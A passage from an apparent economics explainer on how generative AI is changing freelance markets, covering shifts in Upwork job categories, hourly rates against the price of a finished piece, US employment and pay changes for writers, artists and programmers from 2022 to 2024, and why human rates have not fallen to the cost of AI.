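Web development's share of the total fell by about two percentage points, the largest drop of any category, so the early gains for web developers may not have lasted. But mobile development's share rose by slightly more, and programmers who can do both may have lost little.

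Clients seem to be doing some of the writing themselves with AI. Content writing accounts for 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, compared with 1.3% of Upwork posts. In 43 of 63 categories, the share changed as one would expect if ChatGPT were replacing freelancers, falling where people use ChatGPT a lot and rising where they use it little. The other 20 categories moved the opposite way, so replacement is only part of the explanation.

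A freelancer's earnings depend on both the number of jobs and the pay for each. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost both contracts and earnings, and top-rated freelancers did no better than others and perhaps worse. If AI lets less experienced freelancers produce similar work, clients have less reason to pay extra for a reputation. Consistent with this, Siddiq and Zhang studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts and found that credentials and reputation now count for less when clients hire, according to UX Tigers.

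### Hourly rates and the price of a finished piece

Hourly rates on Upwork do not appear to have collapsed, at least for work that involves AI. Chin and colleagues compare posts that ask for AI skills or tools with other posts in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates are only 1.5% higher for the AI-related work, but freelancers hired by the hour work 41% more hours in the first 90 days, and fixed budgets are 52% higher. Clients appear to be buying bigger projects rather than paying more per hour. This comparison does not show how rates changed over time, because the difference would be the same if AI had lowered hourly rates equally for both kinds of work.

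Hourly rates can also hold steady while the price of a finished piece falls. Suppose a writer charges $100 for an article that takes five hours, and AI cuts the time to two hours. If the client doesn't know this and still pays $100, the writer's hourly pay rises from $20 to $50. But a client who uses the same tools may offer $40. The writer would still earn $20 an hour, but would have to sell two and a half articles to make $100.

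*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, suggests that rates are beginning to fall where AI does the same work. When clients and freelancers use the same tools, the price comes to be based on the shorter time the work takes with them. Most of the freelancers used generative AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market. Thirty interviews cannot show how common such price cuts are, but they suggest that researchers should measure what clients pay for a finished piece.

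Official statistics on employees give a rough comparison. They cover staff writers and illustrators but not freelancers, because they leave out the self-employed. The table uses figures from Edlich and Slok's appendix.

| Occupation | Change in employment, 2022–2024 | Change in average real pay, 2022–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers and authors | −11.5% | −12.7% |
| Editors | −5.9% | −5.9% |
| Interpreters and translators | +2.3% | −2.0% |
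| Fine artists, including illustrators | −17.2% | +1.9% |
| Graphic designers | +1.1% | −0.9% |
| Computer programmers | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Software developers | +7.8% | +1.3% |

Writers lost both jobs and pay, as they would if demand for their work had fallen. Artists' pay may have risen slightly only because the worst-paid left. Programmers and software developers do similar work but fared very differently, perhaps because programmers mainly write code to others' specifications. These figures are noisy. In the same data, real pay rose by 33% for fashion designers and fell by 52% for radio announcers, and AI is unlikely to have caused either change. The data also end in 2024, before agents could complete most office tasks in tests.

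### Has any human rate fallen to the cost of AI?

None of these studies finds a human rate close to the cost of AI that could do the same work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which studies firms that replace labour with AI, estimates that AI costs them 20 to 25 times less, so work that used to cost such a firm $50 would now cost $2.00 to $2.50. Even the largest fall in pay that Azar and colleagues estimate, 10.8%, would lower a $50 wage to about $45.

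Zhu's ceiling limits what clients will pay, but freelancers can turn down work at that price. If AI can write an article for $5, a freelancer who needs two hours would have to work for $2.50 an hour to compete. Most would rather do something else, so clients buy fewer articles from people and the price of human writing never falls to $5. The large drop in writing job posts fits this explanation. Prices could fall further where freelancers have few alternatives, which is one reason to watch countries such as Bangladesh.

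The clients who leave also differ from those who stay. Suppose 70 clients pay $30 each for product descriptions and 30 pay $150 each for articles based on original interviews. The average price is $66. If AI takes over all the product descriptions, freelancers lose 70% of their jobs, but the average price rises to $150. Clients who still hire a person are often paying for something AI does not provide, so the rate they pay is not comparable with the cost of AI.

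The cost of checking AI's work also narrows the gap. If AI produces a $100 article for $5 but an employee spends $25 worth of time checking it, the total cost is $30, or about a third of the original price instead of a twentieth. A freelancer whose work needs no checking could therefore charge up to $30.

Many employers have also not yet compared the cost of AI with the cost of workers. According to Brookings, fewer than a fifth of American firms were using AI for any purpose in early 2026, and even fewer used it directly to produce goods and services. A firm that doesn't use AI will go on paying the old rate unless competition from freelancers who have lost other clients pushes it down.
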